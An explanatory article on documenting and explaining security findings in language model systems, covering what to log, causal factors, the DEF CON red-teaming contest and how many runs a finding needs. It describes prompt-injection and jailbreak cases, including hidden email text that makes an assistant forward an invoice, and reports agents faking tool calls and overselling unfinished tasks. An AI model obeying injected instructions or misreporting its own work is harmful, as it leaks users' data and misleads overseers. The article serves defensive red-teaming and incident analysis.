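# Documenting security findings in language model systems: transcripts, context and causal explanation

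## What is a security finding in a language model system, and what does a bare account leave out?

A security finding in a language model system is a documented case in which a tester, user or investigator showed that someone can make the system fail. For example, a chatbot may give instructions that its developer trained it to refuse, or an assistant with access to a mailbox may send a private document to a stranger. A report of the finding can describe only what happened or also explain why. A few screenshots are often enough to describe what happened, but explaining why requires a record of everything that could have affected the outcome, and usually further tests.

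A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes an answer by predicting one token after another. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes several years of testing at Microsoft and points out that the model is usually one component of a larger system. Two applications that run on the same model may be open to very different attacks.

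### An email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that summarises their email and can send messages for them. A tester sends one employee an email containing text that the employee cannot see because its colour matches the background. The text tells the assistant to forward an invoice to an address outside the company. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant writes the summary and also forwards the invoice.

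The system has these parts:

- The model, which takes in text and produces text. The company probably rents it from a provider and reaches it over the internet.
- The system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before anything from the user.
- The user messages, here the request for a summary.
- Retrieved material, meaning whatever the system fetches for the model to work on. Here that is the morning's email, the tester's message included.
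- Tools, which are functions the model can call in order to act, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message.
- Filters, separate programs that check what goes into the model or comes out of it and may block it.
- The scaffold, the software that holds the rest together. It passes text to the model, carries out any tool call the model writes, feeds back the result and repeats.

An agent is a model that runs in such a loop with tools, so it acts as well as answers. A transcript is the ordered record of one run, with every message, model output, tool call and tool result. A log is any record the system produces, including transcripts, times, versions and error messages. Context is everything outside the quoted exchange that could have affected the outcome, such as settings, permissions and filters.

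The tester used prompt injection, in which the model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant never accesses the recruiter's system. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and words the input so that the model does what its safeguards should prevent.

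Red teaming means deliberately looking for such failures. After the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that people in AI mostly used the term as shorthand for testing a model by prompting it, while people with a cybersecurity background still used it to mean breaking into networks.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

People who report failures use four overlapping terms for them. The table follows the definitions in *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who built a shared reporting system for AI flaws.

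| Term | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a stated or implied safety or security policy, whether or not harm has occurred | The assistant will send company documents out on a stranger's instructions |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the vocabulary of security professionals | Mail from anyone reaches a model that can send mail |
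| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the vocabulary of safety engineers | The same conditions |
| Incident | A real event that resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy | A criminal uses the method and obtains a customer's invoice |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. A tester who tries the attack on a test mailbox with made-up invoices has shown a flaw, even though no incident has taken place.

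In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD defines a hazard differently, as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the tester's run could itself count as one. Its definition of an incident requires harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights and obligations, or property, communities or the environment. A forwarded invoice that only breached company policy would be an incident for Longpre and colleagues but probably not for the OECD. The organisers of the DEF CON red-teaming event had no standard definition of a flaw. According to CSET, they settled on behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes how a model should behave.

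### The bare account

Someone could report the email finding in two sentences:

> A tester sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee asked the assistant for a summary, it forwarded an invoice to an address outside the company.

Both sentences are true and useful. They would justify turning off the assistant's ability to send mail that same afternoon. But an engineer who has to repair the system, or another company that uses the same model, cannot learn from them:

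- Which part failed. The model followed text that it should have treated as content to summarise. The scaffold may also have pasted the email in with nothing to mark it as untrusted, a filter may have missed it, and someone decided that the assistant could send mail without asking the employee first.
- Whether it would happen again. The tester may have succeeded on the first attempt or on the fortieth. Another wording, another mailbox or next month's version of the model might give a different result.
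- What would stop it. A better filter, a stricter system prompt and a confirmation step are all plausible, and the two sentences give no reason to prefer any of them.

Official records of real cases can be just as short. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which red teamers placed malicious instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The public vulnerability record, reproduced by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025), rates the problem 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Its description is a single sentence that does not mention email: command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. INCIBE's copy files the weakness under command injection, while the copy at GCVE (2025),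 another vulnerability database, carries an update from November 2026 and a broader injection category. Both copies have the same description, and neither gives a version number for the affected product. Such records are meant to give a vulnerability a common name and number, not a full analysis, but a reader who has only the record could not work out what to change in a similar product.

An explanation useful for repair identifies the conditions without which the failure would not have happened, or would have happened less often, and gives evidence for each. Usually several conditions together made the failure possible or more likely, and investigators call these contributing factors. An explanation of the email case would let the engineer predict the result of a change before making it, and a rerun could then prove the prediction wrong.

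### Why ordinary debugging falls short

Ordinary software raises the same questions, but an engineer can often answer them by repeating the steps that led to the failure, seeing it happen again and finding the line of code responsible. With a language model, any part of this process can fail.

Repeating the steps may not reproduce the failure. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and most systems then pick one partly at random, so the same email can lead to a harmless summary on one run and a forwarded invoice on the next. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a framework for red teaming agents layer by layer, therefore treats jailbreak testing as a statistical exercise, in which the tester asks how often the jailbreak succeeds and under which changes to the prompt. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection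 at about 50% when the attacker gets ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, so *p* is about 0.067, or one in fifteen. This is only a rough guide, because real attackers adjust their approach between attempts. Still, a tester who tried such an attack once would most likely see no failure, and one who succeeded on the first try would not know how unlikely that was.

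The system may also have changed since the finding was made. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that developers of conventional software choose when to adopt a new version of a component and can test it first, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change its behaviour while its name and address stay the same. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 endpoints (the addresses to which programs send their requests) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to single tokens. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, where users might have expected more stability. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius AI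 added that it makes changes regularly. The changes remain unconfirmed, and a small shift in probabilities need not make a model any easier to attack. Still, a failed attempt to reproduce a finding is hard to interpret, because the provider may have fixed the flaw or swapped the model for unrelated reasons, or the model may be unchanged and the attempt may have failed by chance.

Sometimes the instructions around a model change while the model stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) counts three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with modified system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. Ezell and colleagues recount that after one such modification in May 2025, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user's screenshot would have shown the strange answer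 but not the instruction behind it.

A flaw in a language model also can't be traced to a faulty line of code. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what counts as a command and what counts as data. A language model has no such division. It receives one stream of tokens and predicts the next, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. Problems introduced by training can't be traced to a line of code either. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could say only that several changes, each of which had looked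 beneficial, may have combined to cause it.

The cause can also be an ordinary bug. The scaffold is normal code, and a coding agent may fail to correct an error simply because the scaffold does not show it all the terminal messages. The permission to send mail in the invented example is likewise a design decision that an engineer could find and reverse. An investigator has to consider both kinds of cause, and cannot tell from the assistant's behaviour alone which kind was responsible.

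### Where the practice comes from

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security. The person who finds a vulnerability tells the maker privately, and the maker gets time to fix it before publication. Longpre and colleagues build on this practice, but the details that identify an ordinary program do not transfer directly to language models. Developers told the researchers that they need to know a model's version and how the reporter reached it (through a website, a programming interface or someone else's product). Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

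Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. They follow it through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency's tests of classified systems in the 1980s. They criticise AI red teams for now looking mainly for flaws in models, whereas the original exercise questioned the assumptions of a whole organisation.

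Microsoft's red team writes up its cases under five headings: the system, the actor, the techniques and steps, the weakness and the impact. This is clearly better than two sentences of narrative, but an entry under "weakness" can be a guess. In one case, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on an image. They list the weakness as insufficient safety training. The comparison shows that the input channel mattered, but the results would have looked the same if the training had been adequate for both channels and a filter had checked only the text.

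Accident investigation supplies the most developed ideas about causes. Aviation investigators sort causes into four levels: organisational influences, supervision, preconditions and the unsafe act itself. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to agents with three groups of factors. System factors include training, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent interprets its input, decides or acts. For the email assistant, an investigator might list weak checks on incoming text as a system factor, the tester's message and the ability to send mail as contextual factors, and mistaking content for a command as a cognitive error. These are hypotheses, and testing them requires material that public incident databases usually lack, such as an agent's chain of thought (the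 reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts).

Early red-team reports seldom included that much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude and various models at a DEF CON event. Three of the six exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one led to a full public dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Some organisers considered their findings too sensitive to share. Every exercise found problematic behaviour and none led a developer to withhold the model, but descriptions of the remedies often gave too little detail for an outsider to judge whether they had dealt with the risk. The six cases came from public reports and news stories, so the companies may well have kept better records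 internally.

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what a red-teaming report should contain. They proposed that it include at least four items: the resources used, the exercise's success against goals set beforehand, the mitigation steps that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. A report on the email assistant could include all four and still omit the system prompt, the model's version and the hidden text. Their longer list of questions for red teams comes closer to what an explanation needs. It includes which version the team tested, which guardrails were already in place, and whether anyone could reconstruct or reproduce the exercise.

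## What has to be saved along with the transcript?

A transcript of the email assistant's run would show the employee's request, the email the assistant read and the call that sent the invoice. The permissions, the filter settings and the state of the mailbox afterwards are usually stored in other systems. Someone has to save them separately, often before knowing which will matter.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. Execution is the loop in which the model writes, calls tools and gets results back. Outputs are the agent's final submission and its grading. They devised this division for benchmarks (standard sets of scored test tasks), but it also works for security findings. The table below applies it to the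 email assistant and adds the conditions of the test. An investigator could reasonably propose any explanation in the right-hand column, but could not check it without the item beside it.

| | Item to save | Explanation that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | System prompt | The operator told the assistant to carry out requests it found in email |
| | Full message history | An earlier message made forwarding invoices look like part of the job |
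| | Retrieved documents | The scaffold pasted in the email with nothing to mark it as untrusted |
| | Tool definitions | The description of the "send" tool encouraged the model to use it freely |
| | Permissions and approvals | The assistant could write to outside addresses without asking anyone |
| Execution | Every model output | The model wrote a warning, and a filter removed it |
| | Reasoning, where available | The model treated the hidden text as the employee's request |
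| | Tool calls and results | A search result, not the email, supplied the outside address |
| | Errors | The check on recipients crashed and the scaffold carried on |
| | Times | The failures began after an update |
| Outputs | Final state | The mail server blocked the message, so nothing leaked |
| | The judge's rule and verdict | The tester counted an unsent draft as a success |
| Conditions | Model version | The provider's latest version introduced the weakness |
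| | Access route | The provider's website has a filter that its programming interface lacks |
| | Sampling settings | An unusual setting made a rare output common |
| | Filter configuration | The filter checked attachments but not the body of the email |
| | The tester's own instructions | Testers found only leaked invoices because someone told them to look for invoices |
| | Failed attempts | The attack worked once in forty tries |

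### What the model received

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider can each add instructions to a model's input, so it can be hard to work out exactly what the agent saw. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project for comparing agents, found that instructions from benchmarks and scaffolds sometimes conflicted. An investigator with only one set would blame the model for ignoring an instruction when the other set had told it to do something else. By analysing logs, the project also found that a scaffold for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, included real test items among its worked examples. The scores alone would not have revealed this.

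It is safest to keep both the original material and the exact text that the scaffold sent to the model. In the email case, the employee cannot see the hidden text on the screen, but the model probably receives it as plain text without colours. A copy of the model's input would not show that anyone had hidden the instruction, and a picture of the email would leave the instruction out altogether.

The conversation history matters because an attack can stretch over many messages. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed a researcher who had studied requests that a model refuses when a user makes them directly but answers after a longer conversation that hides their purpose. Someone who saved only the last exchange would have an alarming answer to a question that seems innocent.

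Tool definitions can contain an attack. Ezell and colleagues mention tools that look harmless but whose descriptions contain instructions for the model to send user data to an attacker. They also want to know how the agent got access to each tool, for example with the user's login, the developer's login or an account it created. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for storing evidence about agents, includes requests for human approval in that evidence. If the employee clicked "allow" before the invoice went out, the repair might be a clearer approval screen.

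### What happened during the run

Error messages are worth saving because they may affect what the model does next. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents will help with harmful tasks. They looked for runs in which the agent had tried to open files that did not exist. In one run, the "file not found" message included a folder path containing the words "benchmark" and "harmful_tools", and the agent, Claude, then refused the user's request to plagiarise a short story. When the researchers edited the transcript to shorten the path to "tools" and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused.

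A reader who saw the refusal without the error message could take it as evidence that Claude's safety training worked, but another explanation is that the message revealed the test. Meng and colleagues report this for one transcript and do not say how many times they repeated the run, so chance may have played a part. They also do not estimate how much such messages affected AgentHarm scores in general. Nobody could have tried the edit, though, if the log had omitted the tool results. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) uses the case to show why tool outputs matter, and notes that researchers discovered the leak only later.

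Error messages can also show that an agent lacked a program rather than an ability. On InterCode, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-4o solved 68.6% of the tasks. Meng and colleagues noticed that it kept calling programs that weren't installed. After they installed the programs and turned on network access, it solved 78%. A tester who reports that an agent could not break into a system should keep these error messages, since an attacker may install the missing program.

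The model's reasoning may be the only direct evidence of how it interpreted an instruction. In the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking untrusted text more clearly might help with the first problem but probably not with the second. Reasoning text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is better for suggesting an explanation than for proving one.

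Each filter and each additional model also needs its own log. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether a filter examined the malicious email and passed it, or never received it.

### What the run left behind

A transcript records what an agent did and wrote, but it may not show what changed as a result. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) measured this difference by comparing two language model judges that assessed whether agents had caused harm. One judge read the transcript. The other never saw the transcript but could inspect the files and other data the agent had left behind. Both used the same model and the same definitions of harm.

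In two test environments, a file system and a web browser, the transcript judge caught 53% of the confirmed harms. When the researchers counted every harm that either judge reported, the figure was 94%. In a third environment, OS-Harm, the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%. There were 127 confirmed harms in all:

| | Harms |
|---|---|
| Caught by both judges | 66 |
| Caught only from the final state | 33 |
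| Caught only from the transcript | 10 |
| Missed by both | 18 |

In one case the agent had replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The transcript showed that it had saved a card, but not that another card had disappeared. In most of the harms that were visible only in the transcript, the agent followed a harmful instruction without changing anything. The final state also led to more false alarms on OS-Harm, 14 in 86 harmless runs compared with 6 for the transcript. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence did not solve the problem, because that judge gathered less evidence than the one that had only the final state. Examining the transcript and the final state separately and then comparing the results seems better.

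A snapshot from the end of a run may not be enough. In another case, an agent deleted documents, and the judge that inspected the final state could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. For the email assistant, that would include the sent folder, the forwarding rules and the members of any mailing lists. Setia and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent sends a presentation to exactly the group the user named, and only the membership list shows that the group includes an outsider.

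The record should also show how the attack was judged, because the label "success" alone can cover very different answers. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping what the grader received, the rule it applied and its verdict. They cite a scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark that led to a 16% underestimate for the model Sonnet 4.5. In red teaming, the rule can be unclear. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about answers that began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful material, and about bomb instructions that were entirely made up. One practitioner said that an automated judge could give the same prompt different scores.

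### The conditions of the test

The first things to save are the exact model version, the access route and the date, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The sampling settings are next, including temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Dubois and colleagues also list limits on tokens and on the number of steps. Without a record of these limits, a run that hit one can look like a run that the agent ended on its own. The filter's actual configuration matters more than the intended one, since someone may have set it up wrongly, as happened at DEF CON.

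Testers should keep the failed attempts as well as the one that worked. Without the failures, readers can't tell how often the attack works. The failures may also suggest a cause. If two emails differ by one sentence and only one of them triggers the leak, that sentence is the obvious next thing to test.

People are perhaps most likely to forget to save the tester's own instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, the risk they named and whether they gave examples. Some publications printed the instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

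The researchers then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five real sets of instructions, written for human testers by organisations such as Anthropic and Meta, and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For each version, an attacking model wrote 100 prompts, which it then refined for use against five target models, making 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the responses on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 for the analysis.

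| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. Against one heavily guarded model, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when they named a specific harm. Across the experiment, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

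The evidence is strongest for the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers set these themselves. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways, so the results for examples and definitions may partly reflect those other differences. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as a target. However, all the testers were models, and people may respond differently to the same instructions.

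Feffer and colleagues conclude that results can't be interpreted without the instructions given to the testers. This is true of success rates and especially of negative results. A report that testers found no leaks of medical data means little if nobody asked them to look for any. The conclusion seems too strong for a single finding, though. If the assistant forwards the invoice, that shows it can, whatever the tester was told.

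Testers may also inherit choices from other people's data without recording them. Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 12 had created their own red-teaming datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset generally adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. One practitioner had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used set, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. If a report on his tests gave only the name "HarmBench", readers might compare its results with those from a different set of prompts.

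The interviews revealed other gaps. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested only single exchanges. They often left out the setting in which a model would operate and the people it might affect. Eight used human judges in some way, but most interviewees had no specific criteria for choosing them. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, and the study excluded projects centred on security exploits. It is therefore a better guide to academic work on harmful text than to a company's tests of its own email assistant.

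### Matching the record to possible causes

Even a full record does not tell an investigator where to look. For that, Ezell and colleagues break their three groups of factors down into more specific causes and link each group to the information that could reveal it:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so a single one can cause a whole class of incidents. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
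- Contextual factors belong to a particular use. The task may be vague, contain conflicting instructions or allow too little time. Tools may be faulty, insecure or more powerful than the task requires. Information may be missing, wrong or malicious.
- Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Suppose a coding assistant has to add payments to a website. It may overlook code that already exists (observation), fail to grasp that subscribers pay every month (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making) or leave out the handling of errors (action).

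Cognitive errors come last in the chain and result from the other two groups. The terms describe behaviour and do not imply that an agent thinks like a person. They can also make people think they have found the cause when they have not. Some models comply with encoded versions of harmful requests that they would refuse in plain English, and Ezell and colleagues class this as a failure of understanding. An engineer would still need to know whether the safety training had included encoded text and whether any filter had decoded the request.

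The information falls into three kinds. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should include from what developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times, location, anonymised user and session identifiers, and model identifiers |
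| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings such as temperature that are safe to share | Documents on training, components, evaluations and safeguards; a log of changes to training data, methods and scaffold for each version; a secure way to run the same version again |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, functions, instructions, access requirements and use of personal data | Attempted actions, results and errors; the instructions the agent received; how it gained access; the tool's state before, during and after use |

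Activity logs can help investigate all three groups of causes. Documentation and change logs point to system factors, and tool information points to contextual ones. Cognitive errors are the hardest to investigate. Only five of the 18 kinds of information that Ezell and colleagues list are relevant to them: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, the data attached to the logs, the system's configuration and access to the system itself. The last two are useful mainly for rerunning the incident. An outsider who claims that an agent "misunderstood" an email will often have little evidence besides the agent's visible behaviour.

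Much of this material does not last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. A tester who reported a finding after six weeks might therefore learn that the developer had deleted the logs. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited default period because of cost and privacy, but want developers to extend it when an investigation requires it. They also suggest longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, and strict rules on who can opt out.

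Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list of causes is incomplete and that, without regulation, the framework depends on companies' cooperation.

### Making the record trustworthy

The best time to save context is during the run. One InterCode exercise asked for the registered owner of an internet address. By the time Meng and colleagues looked at it, the address had a new owner and the official answer was wrong. Web pages, mailboxes and tool documentation also change. Docent, the team's software, saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine during a run, so researchers can later resume from a chosen point instead of trying to rebuild that state.

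The tested system should not be able to write to the record, because it could falsify entries. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from a July 2026 attack.

Developers often try to protect logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so a later change to an old entry breaks the chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own scaffold. The hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the scaffold revealed all 28. A hash chain protects entries once they are written, but it cannot reveal events that were never logged or entries that were false from the start. *Agent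 Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a log of this kind, explicitly does not aim for completeness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also points out that if the operator keeps the log on its own systems, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

A second source is useful even when nobody has tampered with anything, because agents' descriptions of their own work can be wrong. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, such as an agent declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8% of 4,788 public transcripts and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own. These rates are low, but they may not hold for failure reports, which are not a random sample of an agent's work.

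The wording of a task can also mislead a judge. In a small test by Setia and colleagues, the transcript judge identified the harm in four of six runs. When the task description also included a statement that the action was authorised, it identified the harm in only one of six, although the agent had done the same thing. With so few runs, the difference could be chance. The judge that inspected the final state was right in all six runs with either wording. For the email assistant, the mail server's delivery log would be a second source, showing whether the invoice left the company even if the assistant's summary was wrong.

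## When is one transcript enough, and when are repeated runs needed?

One complete and authentic transcript of the email assistant forwarding the invoice is enough to prove that the assistant can do this. But claims about how often the system fails need repeated runs and varied prompts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept that red teaming often serves as a kind of "existence proof". It turns up examples of bad behaviour, including some nobody had thought to look for, without measuring anything. They object to using attack success rates (the share of attempts that succeed) to claim that one system is safer than another when the measurements do not support the claim.

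One transcript is enough to act on when a single occurrence would be unacceptable or when the repair is easy. Based on one run, the company could make its assistant ask before writing to outside addresses. Repeated runs are needed to show that the model usually obeys hidden text or that a repair has worked. A single harmless run after the repair is very weak evidence, because most runs may have been harmless before it.

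### Generative Red Team 2

The organisers of Generative Red Team 2, a public contest at DEF CON in August 2024, had to decide during the contest how much evidence to require. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest from the judges' perspective. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. The organisers deliberately wrote claims into the model card that no model could meet, then told a packed room that the hackers would fail to find any flaws.

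According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, one claim in the model card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer does not contradict that claim, so a participant had to show that the refusal rate was below 95%.

Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The judges assessed each report for significance (whether the problem was important), evidence (whether the data supported it) and consistency (whether it violated the documentation). McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review. To save time, the judges began with quick checks and returned most reports at that stage. The most common reason for rejection was that a report showed one instance of a known type of failure instead of a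 systematic flaw.

According to CSET, the previous year's contest had focused on one-off prompts, and most participants had never assembled a body of evidence for a flaw. The judges changed the rules twice on the first day. They first split the bounties into $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then discovered that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. By the end of the day, the judges accepted jailbreaks only as evidence of a more general failure, at the $500 level. They accepted that the single jailbreaks were real, but were concerned that one failure might reflect only which attempts the participant chose to show, rather than a systematic problem.

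The contest's software recorded every prompt and every answer, so participants could not submit the failures and leave out the refusals. Spot checks against this record found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. Participants could not mark each answer as safe or unsafe in the software, so they had to explain their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues think adding such labels would improve red teaming more than any other change to the tools.

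While reading the reports, the judges also found that WildGuard had a more permissive setting than they expected. When the filter flagged a request, the system sent it to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal, and OLMo could still comply. Participants could not see this setting, yet many of their reports directly or indirectly reflected it. Someone who got past the safeguards in 90 runs out of 100 would have had strong evidence of a systematic failure but could still have blamed the wrong component. More repetitions would not have corrected that mistake, because identifying the component requires an ablation, which is a rerun with one element changed.

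One of the two participants McGregor and colleagues describe, the "security engineer", began with single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges would not accept them as sufficient. The $50 tier helped, but the engineer was frustrated again when it closed to jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, the engineer learned to show that prompts could systematically bypass WildGuard. This earned two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, out of $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would not have persisted without the early $50 payments, and would not have reached that standard if the judges had not raised it.

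The "policy researcher" tested legal advice, a use that the model card's broad claims seemed to allow. The description matches Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET research fellow who won the prize for the best single submission and wrote CSET's account. Shea-Blymyer first got OLMo to agree with common misreadings of the law, but had to read every answer closely to tell whether it was wrong. Asking about laws that do not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", made the answers easy to judge because any summary had to be invented. Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded, then wrote 12 more when the judges asked for 20. The organisers then changed the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice. Other documentation, which participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice.

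### Why the same input gives different results

Much of the variation is deliberate and depends on the temperature setting. Even at temperature 0, where the system always picks the most probable token, the same input often produces different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

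The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can affect the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. When the researchers substituted routines that keep the order the same for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of their routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A tester who rents a model over the internet usually can't control the batch size or the routines.

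Refusals can also vary between runs of the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices). Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. The range was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 alone and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The labelling model accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes that one model showed at temperature 0.

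Instability varied by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. By that standard, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A tester probably needs more runs when it is unclear what the policy forbids than when this is clear.

### How many runs

If a failure has the same independent chance *p* on every run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To make that chance 95%, the tester needs

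*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

runs, rounded up. For a failure that happens 5% of the time the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs.

| Chance of failure per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same numbers apply after a repair. If the assistant handles the malicious email safely 59 times in a row, the tester has good evidence that the failure rate is now below 5%, but not that the failure is gone.

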